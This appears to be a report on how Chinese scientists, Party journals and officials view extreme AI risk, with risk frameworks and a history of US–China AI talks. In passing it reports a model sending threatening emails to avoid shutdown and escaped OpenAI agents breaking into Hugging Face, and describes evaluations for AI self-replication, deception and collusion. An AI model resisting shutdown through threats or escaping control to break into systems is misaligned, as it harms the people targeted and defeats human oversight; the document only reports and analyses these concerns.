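The signatories want governments and companies to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model would have to be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. A "legal compact" would back these thresholds, rather than promises alone. The signatories consider delay especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall them after release. They also want developers to remove dangerous biological information from these models' training data, as the 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework proposed for weapons knowledge. They admit that this would only slow the spread of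 such knowledge until stronger safeguards exist.

Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, so Yao and Zhang endorsed a rule that would heavily affect their own country's industry. This makes it harder to dismiss their warnings as a way of criticising America. However, the rule would delay only a model's release, and the company could keep developing it.

The official Chinese translation also changes the figures for what is at stake. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at risk, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a mistake in converting the numbers, since Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million. Quoted figures will therefore differ depending on which version they come from.

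### Zhang Bo and Huang Tiejun

Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, worries that today's AI is unreliable, whether or not it ever becomes very intelligent. He divides the field into three generations. The first followed rules that experts wrote, which made it rigid. The second learns from data, but people can't fully explain, predict or control what it does. He hopes that a third generation will fix this by combining knowledge with data.

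He said in 2022 that people used to think they would lose control of robots only when machines became as clever as humans, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". By losing control he meant that systems behave unpredictably, not that they resist their operators. At the time he considered deepfake fraud a serious danger but dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. The London signatories, who had four more years of progress to judge by, take seriously the risk that people will use AI to create biological weapons.

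Zhang would use law and public pressure against people who misuse AI, and thorough testing and supervision against accidents. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

He expects people to lose control of machines smarter than they are, and he wants to restrict such machines. He also thinks that a machine can't become intelligent if it has to obey completely, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right on both points, engineering can't produce a very intelligent machine that always obeys, and people have to decide how much intelligence to allow, but he doesn't propose a limit.

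Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015, well before most of his colleagues discussed the question, he argued that nothing fundamental prevents a machine from surpassing the human brain. He was hopeful about this and thought such a "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than people. He co-wrote the 2021 paper that listed "autonomous consciousness" among the dangers of general AI.

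Huang is frightened by AI because it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people do. He compares sudden dangers to the first atomic bomb, which alarmed everyone at once, and gradual ones to pollution from chemical fertiliser, which people noticed late. He counts the mass of poor machine-written text among the gradual dangers. In 2024 he predicted that in about twenty years AI would be able to do everything people can. That forecast now looks slow, at least for some kinds of work. The London signatories reported that leading systems already need only hours for coding jobs that would take expert teams weeks.

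He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In mid-2025 he said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear, though he didn't renounce the letter. Stronger defences make sense against hackers, since defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws. They help less if developers can't control the model itself, because they might not be able to control the AI used for defence either.

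Huang also wants as much investment in handling risks as in development, but doubts this will happen. His own academy hasn't published much safety research.

### Zhou Bowen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the most active centres of AI safety research in China. He previously worked at IBM in the United States for over a decade and led AI at the online retailer JD.com. He is mainly concerned that developers are improving AI's capabilities much faster than its safety.

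Zhou calls his remedy the "AI-45° Law". It holds that AI's ability and safety should improve at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. This makes more sense as a complaint about budgets and priorities than as a strict law, because neither quantity has an agreed unit and the angle changes with the scale one picks. Zhou also wants developers to "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards. But his laboratory's main example, SafeWork-R1, went through much the same training as other reasoning models.

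The laboratory's more practical contribution is a system of warning lines. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a "yellow line" that an AI system reaches before the "red line" of unacceptable danger. Developers need only do basic tests on systems below the yellow line, but need stricter safeguards for those above it. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI turned the idea into a voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers. A model crosses one of the framework's red lines for biology if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread.

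*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) tested recent models in seven areas. For each area, the researchers asked where people would use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. A model in the green zone can go into routine use, one in the yellow zone needs tighter control, and one in the red zone should not be developed or released any further.

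No model crossed a red line, but the results varied:

- **Hacking, and AI research without human control:** every model stayed below the yellow line.
- **Self-replication and deception:** most models were green, but some reasoning models were yellow.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** most models were yellow, because they were good at changing people's minds.
- **Biological and chemical risks:** the researchers couldn't rule out yellow for most models.

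The seventh area was collusion between AI systems.

These results were soon out of date. Nine months later, the London signatories wrote that leading systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which is hard to reconcile with a green rating for hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), including Zhou, had already updated five of the areas in a February version of the report.

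Fast progress is also a problem for the warning lines. Suppose a test scores models on hacking, with the yellow line at 60 and the red line at 80. A model that scores 58 gets only basic checks. If its successor scores 83, it crosses both lines at once and nobody gets a warning. The gap between the lines has to be bigger than the largest likely jump between consecutive tests, plus the error in the tests. The 2025 version of the state's AI Safety Governance Framework warned of such a "leap". Testing during training would help because the jumps would be smaller.

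The laboratory also cannot enforce a red line. If a company's model crossed one, the company or a regulator would have to stop it.

### Experts with other priorities

Zhu Songchun, who heads the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University, hardly discusses catastrophe. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) reports that in January 2025 he described the race to general AI as a struggle over confidence and over who controls the narrative. He argued that when Americans tell everyone that general AI requires enormous amounts of data, computing power and chips, other countries lose confidence, investors send their money to the United States, and America's lead grows. He wants China to try its own methods, with "small data, big tasks" and agents that act on values instead of patterns in data.

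Nine days after Zhu's speech, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models despite US chip controls. This partly supported his argument, but R1 was a large language model, the kind of AI he thinks the field relies on too much.

Zhu thinks safety should come from testing an AI's values along with its abilities, and he has developed a test modelled on the way psychologists assess infants. The test could be useful, although a capable system might learn to give the right answers about values without acting on them. His aim also fits poorly with official descriptions of AI as a tool, because he wants machines that notice for themselves what needs doing and decide according to their own values. He even says that intelligence works by "subjective idealism", which is a surprising phrase from a member of a national political advisory body in a Marxist state,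 though a state-run news service published it.

Gao Wen considers the danger serious but remote. In their 2021 paper, he and Huang warned that an AI that kept improving itself would bring catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. In 2024 Gao called general AI a distant possibility. The two views are consistent, but an official who heard only the second would probably feel less urgency.

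Younger engineers can have different fears. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose attack on Anthropic went viral in September 2026, expects AI to match his skill at programming chips within a year. He imagines two futures, one in which everyone lives better and one in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and says he helps build it only because others would anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race," he wrote, in Irene Zhang's translation. His remedy conflicts with the London statement, because if a model is open and cheap, attackers can use it too.

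### What developers do

Chinese developers have promised more than they have published. Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen leading developers had released results of risk evaluations. Nobody seems to have updated the count. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it kept the results private. When a company publishes no results, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, found something worrying, or never ran the tests.

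Companies' safety promises have become somewhat more specific. In July 2025 companies updated their joint safety pledge at a session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association, and five new companies signed. The signatories promised to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which probably includes biology and hacking, though the pledge doesn't mention either.

State-linked researchers do some of the testing. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two as high-risk. One concern was how often someone without expertise could get a complete attack program from a model.

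The newest sign of change is a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, which Concordia AI published in November 2026 with Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Zhipu. The developer's participation matters because Zhipu promised a safety framework at the 2024 Seoul summit but had not published one by early 2026. A shared framework is still not a commitment by a company to hold back a particular model.

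Open models do have safety benefits. The Straits Times reported that after escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for the work.

Zhipu is also pursuing the kind of AI that worries the scientists most. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie calls self-improving AI a critical path to general AI and acknowledges that it creates new risks for human oversight. According to Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the company wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Yet its chief executive signed the 2024 Beijing statement, which ruled out AI that improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Zhipu could say that its managers approve the training before it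 starts, which might satisfy the statement's wording, but they would be approving changes that nobody had yet seen.

Zhipu is not alone in this. In September 2026, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies released a report called "The Last AI Built by Humans", which sets out five stages towards AI that improves without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Two months earlier, Xue Lan had said that people must avoid reaching that point.

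### How typical the signatories are

The scientists who sign international statements are a small, senior group, and several have worked in the United States. They chose to attend meetings about AI safety, so their agreement is weak evidence of what colleagues who stayed away think. There seems to be no recent survey of Chinese AI researchers that shows how many share their view of extreme risk.

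Journalists and analysts give a rough idea of what Chinese technical experts think about extreme risk. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times, says that warnings of doom feel remote and Western to many people in China. Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect general AI but don't take superintelligence as seriously. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) finds that technologists and policy experts are mostly sceptical about slowing down. Some doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that a slowdown could work. But a few influential policy experts told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were increasingly worried and interested in slowing the pace.

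Those private conversations suggest that policy experts, at least, may be more concerned than public statements indicate. Signatures on joint statements may exaggerate concern, because a scientist can sign without agreeing with every line.

### Experts and ideological institutions on four questions

| Question | Technical experts | Ideological institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI only a tool? | Mostly no: Yao expects a teammate, Zhu wants an agent with values | Yes, in *Qiushi*'s July 2026 essay |
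| Can it act against its makers? | Yes, through badly specified goals | Many Marxist scholars say no; *Qiushi* said yes in November 2026 |
| Which risk comes first? | Unreliable systems for Zhang Bo; cyberattacks for the London signatories | Political security, in Party doctrine |
| Should development ever pause? | Some say yes, under set conditions | They print general appeals for caution but don't call for a pause |

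The two groups overlap. Huang and Zhou run state-backed laboratories, Zhang Bo used to direct a state key laboratory, and Xue Lan chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms. *People's Daily* interviewed both Xue and Zeng Yi. Zeng told a Beijing forum in July 2026 that AI could wipe out humanity, according to the news site Guancha. So the table compares what people write in different roles more than two camps.

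The disagreement over whether AI is a tool is partly a matter of emphasis. When Yao calls AI a teammate, he is describing how students and researchers will work with it, and he could still agree with Wen Ping that people should be in charge. The experts' account of how control could fail is much harder to reconcile with the tool argument. The *Science* paper describes how a system could work against people even though they built it and chose its reward.

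The gap on the second question has narrowed quickly. On 16 November, four months after its essay on AI as a tool, *Qiushi* warned that AI could improve so fast that it developed goals at odds with human expectations and threatened human survival. According to Thibodeau, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may reflect only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slower development, but it shows that the Party's theoretical press does not dismiss runaway AI as a Western fantasy.

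The experts and the Party differ most on political security. Neither the London statement nor the Shanghai laboratory's seven areas include threats to Party rule as such. Persuasion and manipulation come closest, since a persuasive model could change people's minds about the Party. A censor and a safety researcher could use the same test for this ability, but they would react differently to a model that persuaded people of something true but unwelcome to the Party.

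The pauses these experts propose are limited or conditional. Huang's letter proposed a six-month pause, the London signatories would delay a release when tests show dangerous hacking ability, and the Shanghai laboratory would stop work at a red line. Zhang Hongjiang takes a milder position. He told Yicai Global in September 2026 that developers should put more effort into testing models than into extending their capabilities. Party media could find such proposals easier to accept than a general slowdown, because they apply to a dangerous model from any country and don't require China to stay behind. The Shanghai laboratory would still have to persuade a Chinese company to give up a product that its foreign rivals might go on to sell.

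## Whether these institutions shape what leaders believe

Party schools, Party journals and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences could be related to the leadership's views on AI in three ways. They could give leaders new ideas. They could repeat and explain what leaders have already said. Or they could matter little, because scientists reach leaders by other routes. These accounts make different predictions about who will use a new idea first.

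| Account | Who uses the idea first | Who follows | What would be strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | Party theorists | Leaders | Xi adopts an unusual idea that only theorists had discussed |
| Repetition | Leaders | Party journals, newspapers and scholars | Party texts change only after a speech |
| Expert route | Scientists and technical committees | Leaders, then the Party press | Xi adopts a technical distinction that theorists had ignored |

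For instance, if Xi called for a profession of people who live entirely apart from AI, Weng Chunlu's 2025 article would be the obvious source, and the formation account would look much stronger. No such borrowing is known. Different accounts can also be right about different ideas.

### How ideas reach the top

Ministers and provincial leaders take courses at the Central Party School, but ideas there mostly pass from the top leaders to the students. Xi often opens the seminars for the most senior officials, so they hear his view before discussing it. The school may have more influence over the long run, since some of its students will eventually join the Politburo and may bring Marxist habits of thought with them. A search for the first use of a phrase wouldn't detect that influence. Xi also headed the school for five years before he became general secretary, so he had plenty of opportunity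 to influence it.

More is known about Politburo study sessions, which Hu Jintao introduced soon after he became general secretary in 2002. They last about two hours, and usually an academic lectures before the general secretary makes closing remarks. According to ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor, Party staff choose the lecturer and work on the text until it suits the leader's priorities. A professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 spent over three months preparing, and lecturers may rehearse three times. The lecture is therefore unlikely to surprise Xi, and the contributor thinks the sessions mostly settle and broadcast what he already believes.

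The choice of lecturer is still informative. Gao Wen lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, did so in April 2025. Neither came from a Party school. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that past uses of technology had caused "disasters for humanity". ChinaTalk's contributor counts Gao among those who have warned about risk, but Gao published his warning about general AI three years after his lecture, so it doesn't show what he told the Politburo.

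Scientists also brief the national legislature, where they can warn officials about AI and repeat the leader's words in the same speech. Tan Tieniu, then a senior official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, opened a lecture to the legislature's Standing Committee with a letter from Xi about the benefits of AI. He also told the committee that AI was a double-edged sword and might lead to "loss of control over security" (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He probably meant that security problems could become unmanageable, not that an AI could escape human control.

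Advisory posts give experts more regular access. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that Chinese advisory bodies consist largely of academics, whereas technology executives often dominate the American debate. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Zeng Yi sits on a national committee for AI governance. In his speech to scientists on 8 July 2026, Xi asked the China Association for Science and Technology to serve "sound policymaking by the Party and government", according to Xinhua.

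Internal reports are the hardest channel of influence to study. Xinhua and the Academy of Social Sciences, which also publish openly, both send restricted bulletins to officials, and leaders sometimes write instructions on them. Universities also write for officials and occasionally publish the results. In a "Decision Reference" brief from a Tsinghua research centre, Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argued that a non-binding 2024 document on chatbot security was an important first step, because a national body had finally specified what to assess. The brief does not show whether any decision-maker read it.

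### The July 2024 decision and its guides

After leaders adopted the idea of AI safety, it received one clause in the Central Committee's 50-page decision of July 2024. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* counts 300 reform measures in the document, all due by 2029. Sheehan translates the AI safety clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

The clause doesn't name any risks, but it follows disaster relief, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity in the subsection on public security. Sheehan therefore thinks the clause is about large-scale threats to the public, especially since the Committee covered AI-generated content in a different section.

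It is hard to tell who wanted the clause included. China Media Project (2024) notes that both Politburo members and prominent scientists had acknowledged in the preceding months that AI could be disastrous for humanity. The China analyst Neil Thomas, quoted in UTS's *Steady as Xi goes?*, thinks the official account of the drafting shows that Xi "increasingly discourages internal policy discussions". If so, Party theorists had few chances to argue for the clause, and scientists may also have had few.

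The Party then issued guides telling officials how to read the decision. Study Press, which belongs to the Propaganda Department, and Party Building Books Publishing Press, which belongs to the Organization Department, published one called *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. The Organization Department manages officials' careers. The guide is designed to repeat the decision, and a typical answer quotes a sentence from it, gives the reasons for that sentence and lists what officials should do.

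But repeating such a short clause leaves a lot of room for interpretation. According to Sheehan, an official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in *People's Daily* and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

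Six months after the decision, Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the Academy of Social Sciences, gave it another emphasis. Their article, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, presented regulation partly as a way to remove institutional obstacles to economic growth. It appeared in a university journal's column on studying the plenum. All these writers were explaining a decision the leaders had already made, so their writings don't support the formation account. But anyone who had to apply the clause would have learned more about its meaning from these writings than from the clause itself.

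### Who spoke first about human control

Human control is a good idea to trace because scientists, regulators, Xi and *Qiushi* have all written or spoken about it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi calls for "controllable" AI |
| 2021 | Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues warn of catastrophe from self-improving AI; Xue Lan's committee asks that AI be "always under human control" |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative makes the same demand |
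| September 2024 | TC260 describes a future AI that copies itself and seeks power |
| September 2025 | TC260 adds a principle of preventing loss of control |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi speaks of AI's "increasingly apparent" double-edged effect |
| 15 July 2026 | *Qiushi* publishes its essay on AI as a tool |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi asks countries to "forestall loss of control" |
| 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi* warns that AI with its own goals could threaten human survival |

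In this record, experts and technical committees raise loss of control early, and the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, raises it late. Wen Ping's July essay ends by quoting a speech Xi gave a week earlier, as the repetition account predicts. But it doesn't mention loss of control, which was the newest point in Xi's speech two days later. TC260 had been writing about that danger for almost two years by then, whereas *Qiushi*'s clearest warning came four months after Xi's. This timing best fits the expert route and counts against the idea that Xi learned to worry about runaway AI from *Qiushi*.

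Writing for DigiChina, Arcesati instead suggests that the essay, taken at face value, shows the Party moving towards a broad idea of human control that includes people's judgement and power. She may be right, but her reading assumes that the essay represents the leadership's views, and in his own speech Xi put more emphasis on systems getting out of control.

The same record doesn't prove that scientists persuaded Xi. Sheehan treats the 2023 initiative as the moment when top leaders endorsed the language of Xue's committee, but Xi had asked for controllable AI in 2018, three years before the committee responded with something more specific. The experts may have been working out what "controllable" should mean, in which case the idea went from Xi to the experts and back.

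Scientists also write about most dangers long before politicians do, so finding their warnings first isn't very informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that scientists influenced Xi on this point. If they did, their warnings would almost certainly appear before his, say with a probability of 95%. If they didn't, their warnings might still come first 85% of the time. Seeing them come first should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 53%:

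0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53.

These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever scientists were likely to speak first anyway.

Leaders and scientists may also have reacted separately to the same events. Both Politburo sessions on AI came roughly two and a half years after a foreign breakthrough, the first after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 and the second after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu attributes the new attention to safety to Chinese models catching up with the world's best. Beijing could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as distant while Chinese models were far behind.

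Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more broadly that Chinese leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten ideological control when they feel strong. DeepSeek's success made them more confident, but the economy was still weak, so they now have reasons both to tighten control and to favour growth. This argument explains the timing of political controls better than it explains Xi's interest in systems that escape control. Still, it shows how policy could change without any adviser changing a leader's mind.

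Publication order can also be a misleading guide to influence. On 14 July 2026, *People's Daily* printed a commentary, translated by Sinocism, that urged countries to work together on a global AI governance system that was fair, reasonable, and "universally beneficial and inclusive". Three days later Xi gave his Shanghai speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System*. The speech's Chinese title is the newspaper's phrase without "universally beneficial and inclusive". It is far more likely that the commentator knew the theme of the coming speech, or that both texts drew on wording already in official use, than that the commentary influenced Xi.

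Quotations are no more reliable. Zhang Shuhua, who heads the Academy of Social Sciences' politics institute, and Zhang Xiatian open *生成式人工智能的智慧监管* (2025), an article on regulating generative AI, with Xi's description of AI as a strategic technology. Chinese scholars quote the leader by convention, whether or not they got their ideas from him. Wen Ping quotes Xi in the last paragraph, after a long argument from Marx and the Chinese classics, so the rest of the essay could have been written before Xi spoke.

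Distinctive wording would be better evidence of influence than dates. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks Xi clearly echoed the views of Andrew Yao and Xue Lan in April 2025, when he asked for early warning of AI risks. Two months earlier, a group of Chinese scholars had proposed "early warning thresholds" for potentially catastrophic AI. But Chinese officials also use "early warning" for floods and epidemics, so Xi could have gotten the phrase elsewhere.

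The contributor's second example is the phrase "public good". Xue had led a report that called AI safety a "global public good", because everyone gains when a dangerous system is made safe. In April 2025 Xi said that AI itself could be an "international public good", in a passage about helping developing countries use it. If he took the phrase from Xue, he dropped the argument about safety.

Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks, as TC260 had before him. This is a stronger clue because the distinction is technical and rarely appears in the Marxist essays. But Xi could have used the terms in his speech without their having changed what he believed.

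### How scholars built a safety institute

Experts have had more visible success in creating an institution. The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its history through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The main figures, none of whom works at a Party school or Party journal, were Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads Tsinghua's CISS.

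The idea of a national AI safety institute came from abroad. Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which Chinese officials and scientists attended. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference spoke in favour of a Chinese institute, and some people took the Central Committee's decision a month later as encouragement. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up organisations, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the national institute. Zeng announced one network in June and presented another, under a different name, at the United Nations in September.

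The result was a coalition, so the government didn't have to choose a winner. Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its main job was to represent China abroad. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and it didn't test models, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English. Fu Ying said it had government support, but it wasn't clear from which department. The name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

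This is good evidence that well-connected scholars can get the state to back a project, but weaker evidence that they changed what leaders believe. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted a role in international discussions, and a leader can want that without sharing the founders' fears. They write only that Xi's April 2025 remarks suggest the group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking.

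They proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of the association's influence at home. At the conference, the association convened the session where companies updated their safety pledge, but the pledge was voluntary.

### The worries that leaders hear most

Prominent people in China raise other problems with AI besides catastrophe. In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Daniel Fu (2025) found five main kinds of doubt among academics, engineers, officials and the media.

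| Worry | Example |
|---|---|
| Uncoordinated investment | Tan Tieniu warned that provinces were duplicating projects and could end up with overcapacity and bad debts |
| Hype | Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, said large models were still far from being real production tools |
| Jobs | Cai Fang of the Academy of Social Sciences said the gains from technology don't trickle down to employment |
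| Weak growth | Wu Xiaoying of Peking University said heavy investment in AI hadn't raised productivity across the economy |
| Social and safety risks | Andrew Yao spoke of "existential risks" and cited a model that sent threatening emails to avoid a shutdown |

Four of the five worries are largely about economics. The study is a collection of examples, not a survey, so it can't show how common each worry is. But it suggests that a leader who listened to many experts would hear about wasted money and lost jobs more often than about AI escaping human control.

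Daniel Fu believes that leaders increasingly take these concerns into account. His best evidence is that Xi asked officials in July 2025 whether every province really ought to be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Tan had already made much the same complaint at that year's meetings of the legislature and its advisory body, and *People's Daily* took up the theme in August. This sequence looks like a clear case of the expert route.

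Tan's influence on Xi looks less clear when an earlier text is considered. The official guide to the July 2024 decision had already told officials not to "rush into" new industries or create bubbles. The guide and Tan use the same Chinese phrase, 一哄而上, for everyone rushing in at once. Tan may have been applying an approved warning to AI, and Xi may have been repeating a concern the Party already had.

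The evidence on jobs is similar. *Qiushi* published a call in July 2025 for an "employment-first" strategy with better unemployment insurance and pensions, eight months before the new Five-Year Plan promised more help for workers affected by AI. The timing suggests that the journal shaped leaders' views, but the explainer on the 2024 decision had listed employment among AI's risks a year before the *Qiushi* article. Public opinion probably mattered too. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, finds that fear of losing work to AI extends from ordinary people to policy experts and, as far as he can tell, to senior officials. The Party is also worried about the fear itself, and leaders can recognize without a theorist's help that unemployed people may cause unrest.

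### What officials can say and what they have to answer for

Even if ideological institutions rarely give Xi new ideas, they can still affect how lower officials carry out the ideas he has. These officials have to turn a speech into budgets, rules and reports written in approved language. An official who spends money on a danger that no Party text mentions will find the spending hard to justify if the project fails. She may also have to answer for ignoring a danger on the official list if there is an accident.

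The steps from a leader's speech to an official's duty are fairly easy to trace. In April 2025 Xi asked for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In March 2026 the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 included almost the same list. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis in Concordia AI's newsletter, such plans influence budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives for years. The industry minister then told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". He did not need a view of his own about runaway AI to say this.

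Technical institutes use leaders' words in the same way. In December 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology opened a report on managing AI risks, *人工智能风险治理报告*, with Xi's 2023 initiative. The body of the report gives companies practical advice on identifying, assessing and responding to risks. The reference to Xi adds nothing to that advice, but it makes it harder for another official to dismiss the work as a foreign preoccupation.

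The people who explain a speech can also change its emphasis. The day after Xi's Shanghai address, a scholar from a Fudan University think tank praised its global perspective on state television. Xi had used the image of a "double-edged sword" to warn China's own scientists about AI. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* repeated the image but used Western industrial civilisation as its example of technology that brings "chaos, plunder, and even war". An official who knew only the Global Times version could reasonably conclude that the danger was mainly Western.

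This influence has limits. TC260 wrote about an AI that seizes power nearly two years before Xi is known to have spoken of AI and "loss of control" together, so a technical committee doesn't always have to wait for the leader's exact words. But it could already rely on the term "controllable" and the 2023 initiative, both broad enough to cover almost any risk.

That breadth also makes it easy for officials to comply without doing much. The only concrete AI risks the Five-Year Plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. A provincial official who wants to fund shutdown tests can now cite Xi on loss of control, but a less interested official can buy a deepfake detector and report that the province is following the plan.

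## What the framing means for US–China safety talks

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a regular government dialogue on AI, so Chinese diplomats now have to express the Party's ideas in terms that Americans will accept. The two sides can easily agree on "human control", at least in writing, but other terms could cause trouble the first time something goes wrong.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

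The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) counts both events as progress.

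AI talks under President Trump began as part of trade talks. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi, who was in Washington on a state visit, told Trump that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) also reports that he asked both sides to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and to keep it under human control.

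The leaders agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry for a date, and the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the responsible Chinese authorities. A caption in a Caixin opinion article by Gilad Abiri on 24 November still described the round as due that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at their third meeting of the year, and the governments may count that as the round.

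The two sides described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control".

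### What the studies of overlap found

Two studies compared American and Chinese texts on AI before the 2026 talks began. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials, senior academics and company experts. They first searched for the usual Chinese term for general AI, then took further search terms from the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". Experts in both countries feared systems that escape human control and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

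The main difference was that Chinese texts also covered political content. Under the 2024 security requirements from TC260, the Chinese standards committee, providers had to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The same document required providers to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row or five times in a day.

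Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they describe their method as subjective and not comprehensive. Their study therefore shows that some influential people in both countries worry about these risks, but not how many do.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two countries more systematically. In April 2024 they gathered 44 policy and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, and picked out 430 passages about specific risks or ways of governing AI. They then judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject.

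| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users can't see how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and the public |
| Moderate | Bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous abilities, weak cybersecurity, systems that fail in new conditions | Audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, limits on inputs, liability, trial schemes |

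Weak agreement on disclosure is discouraging for an incident channel, although the disclosure category covers much more than warnings between governments. Siddiqui and colleagues also found some concern in Chinese documents about systems that copy themselves or evade oversight, but American documents discuss this far more.

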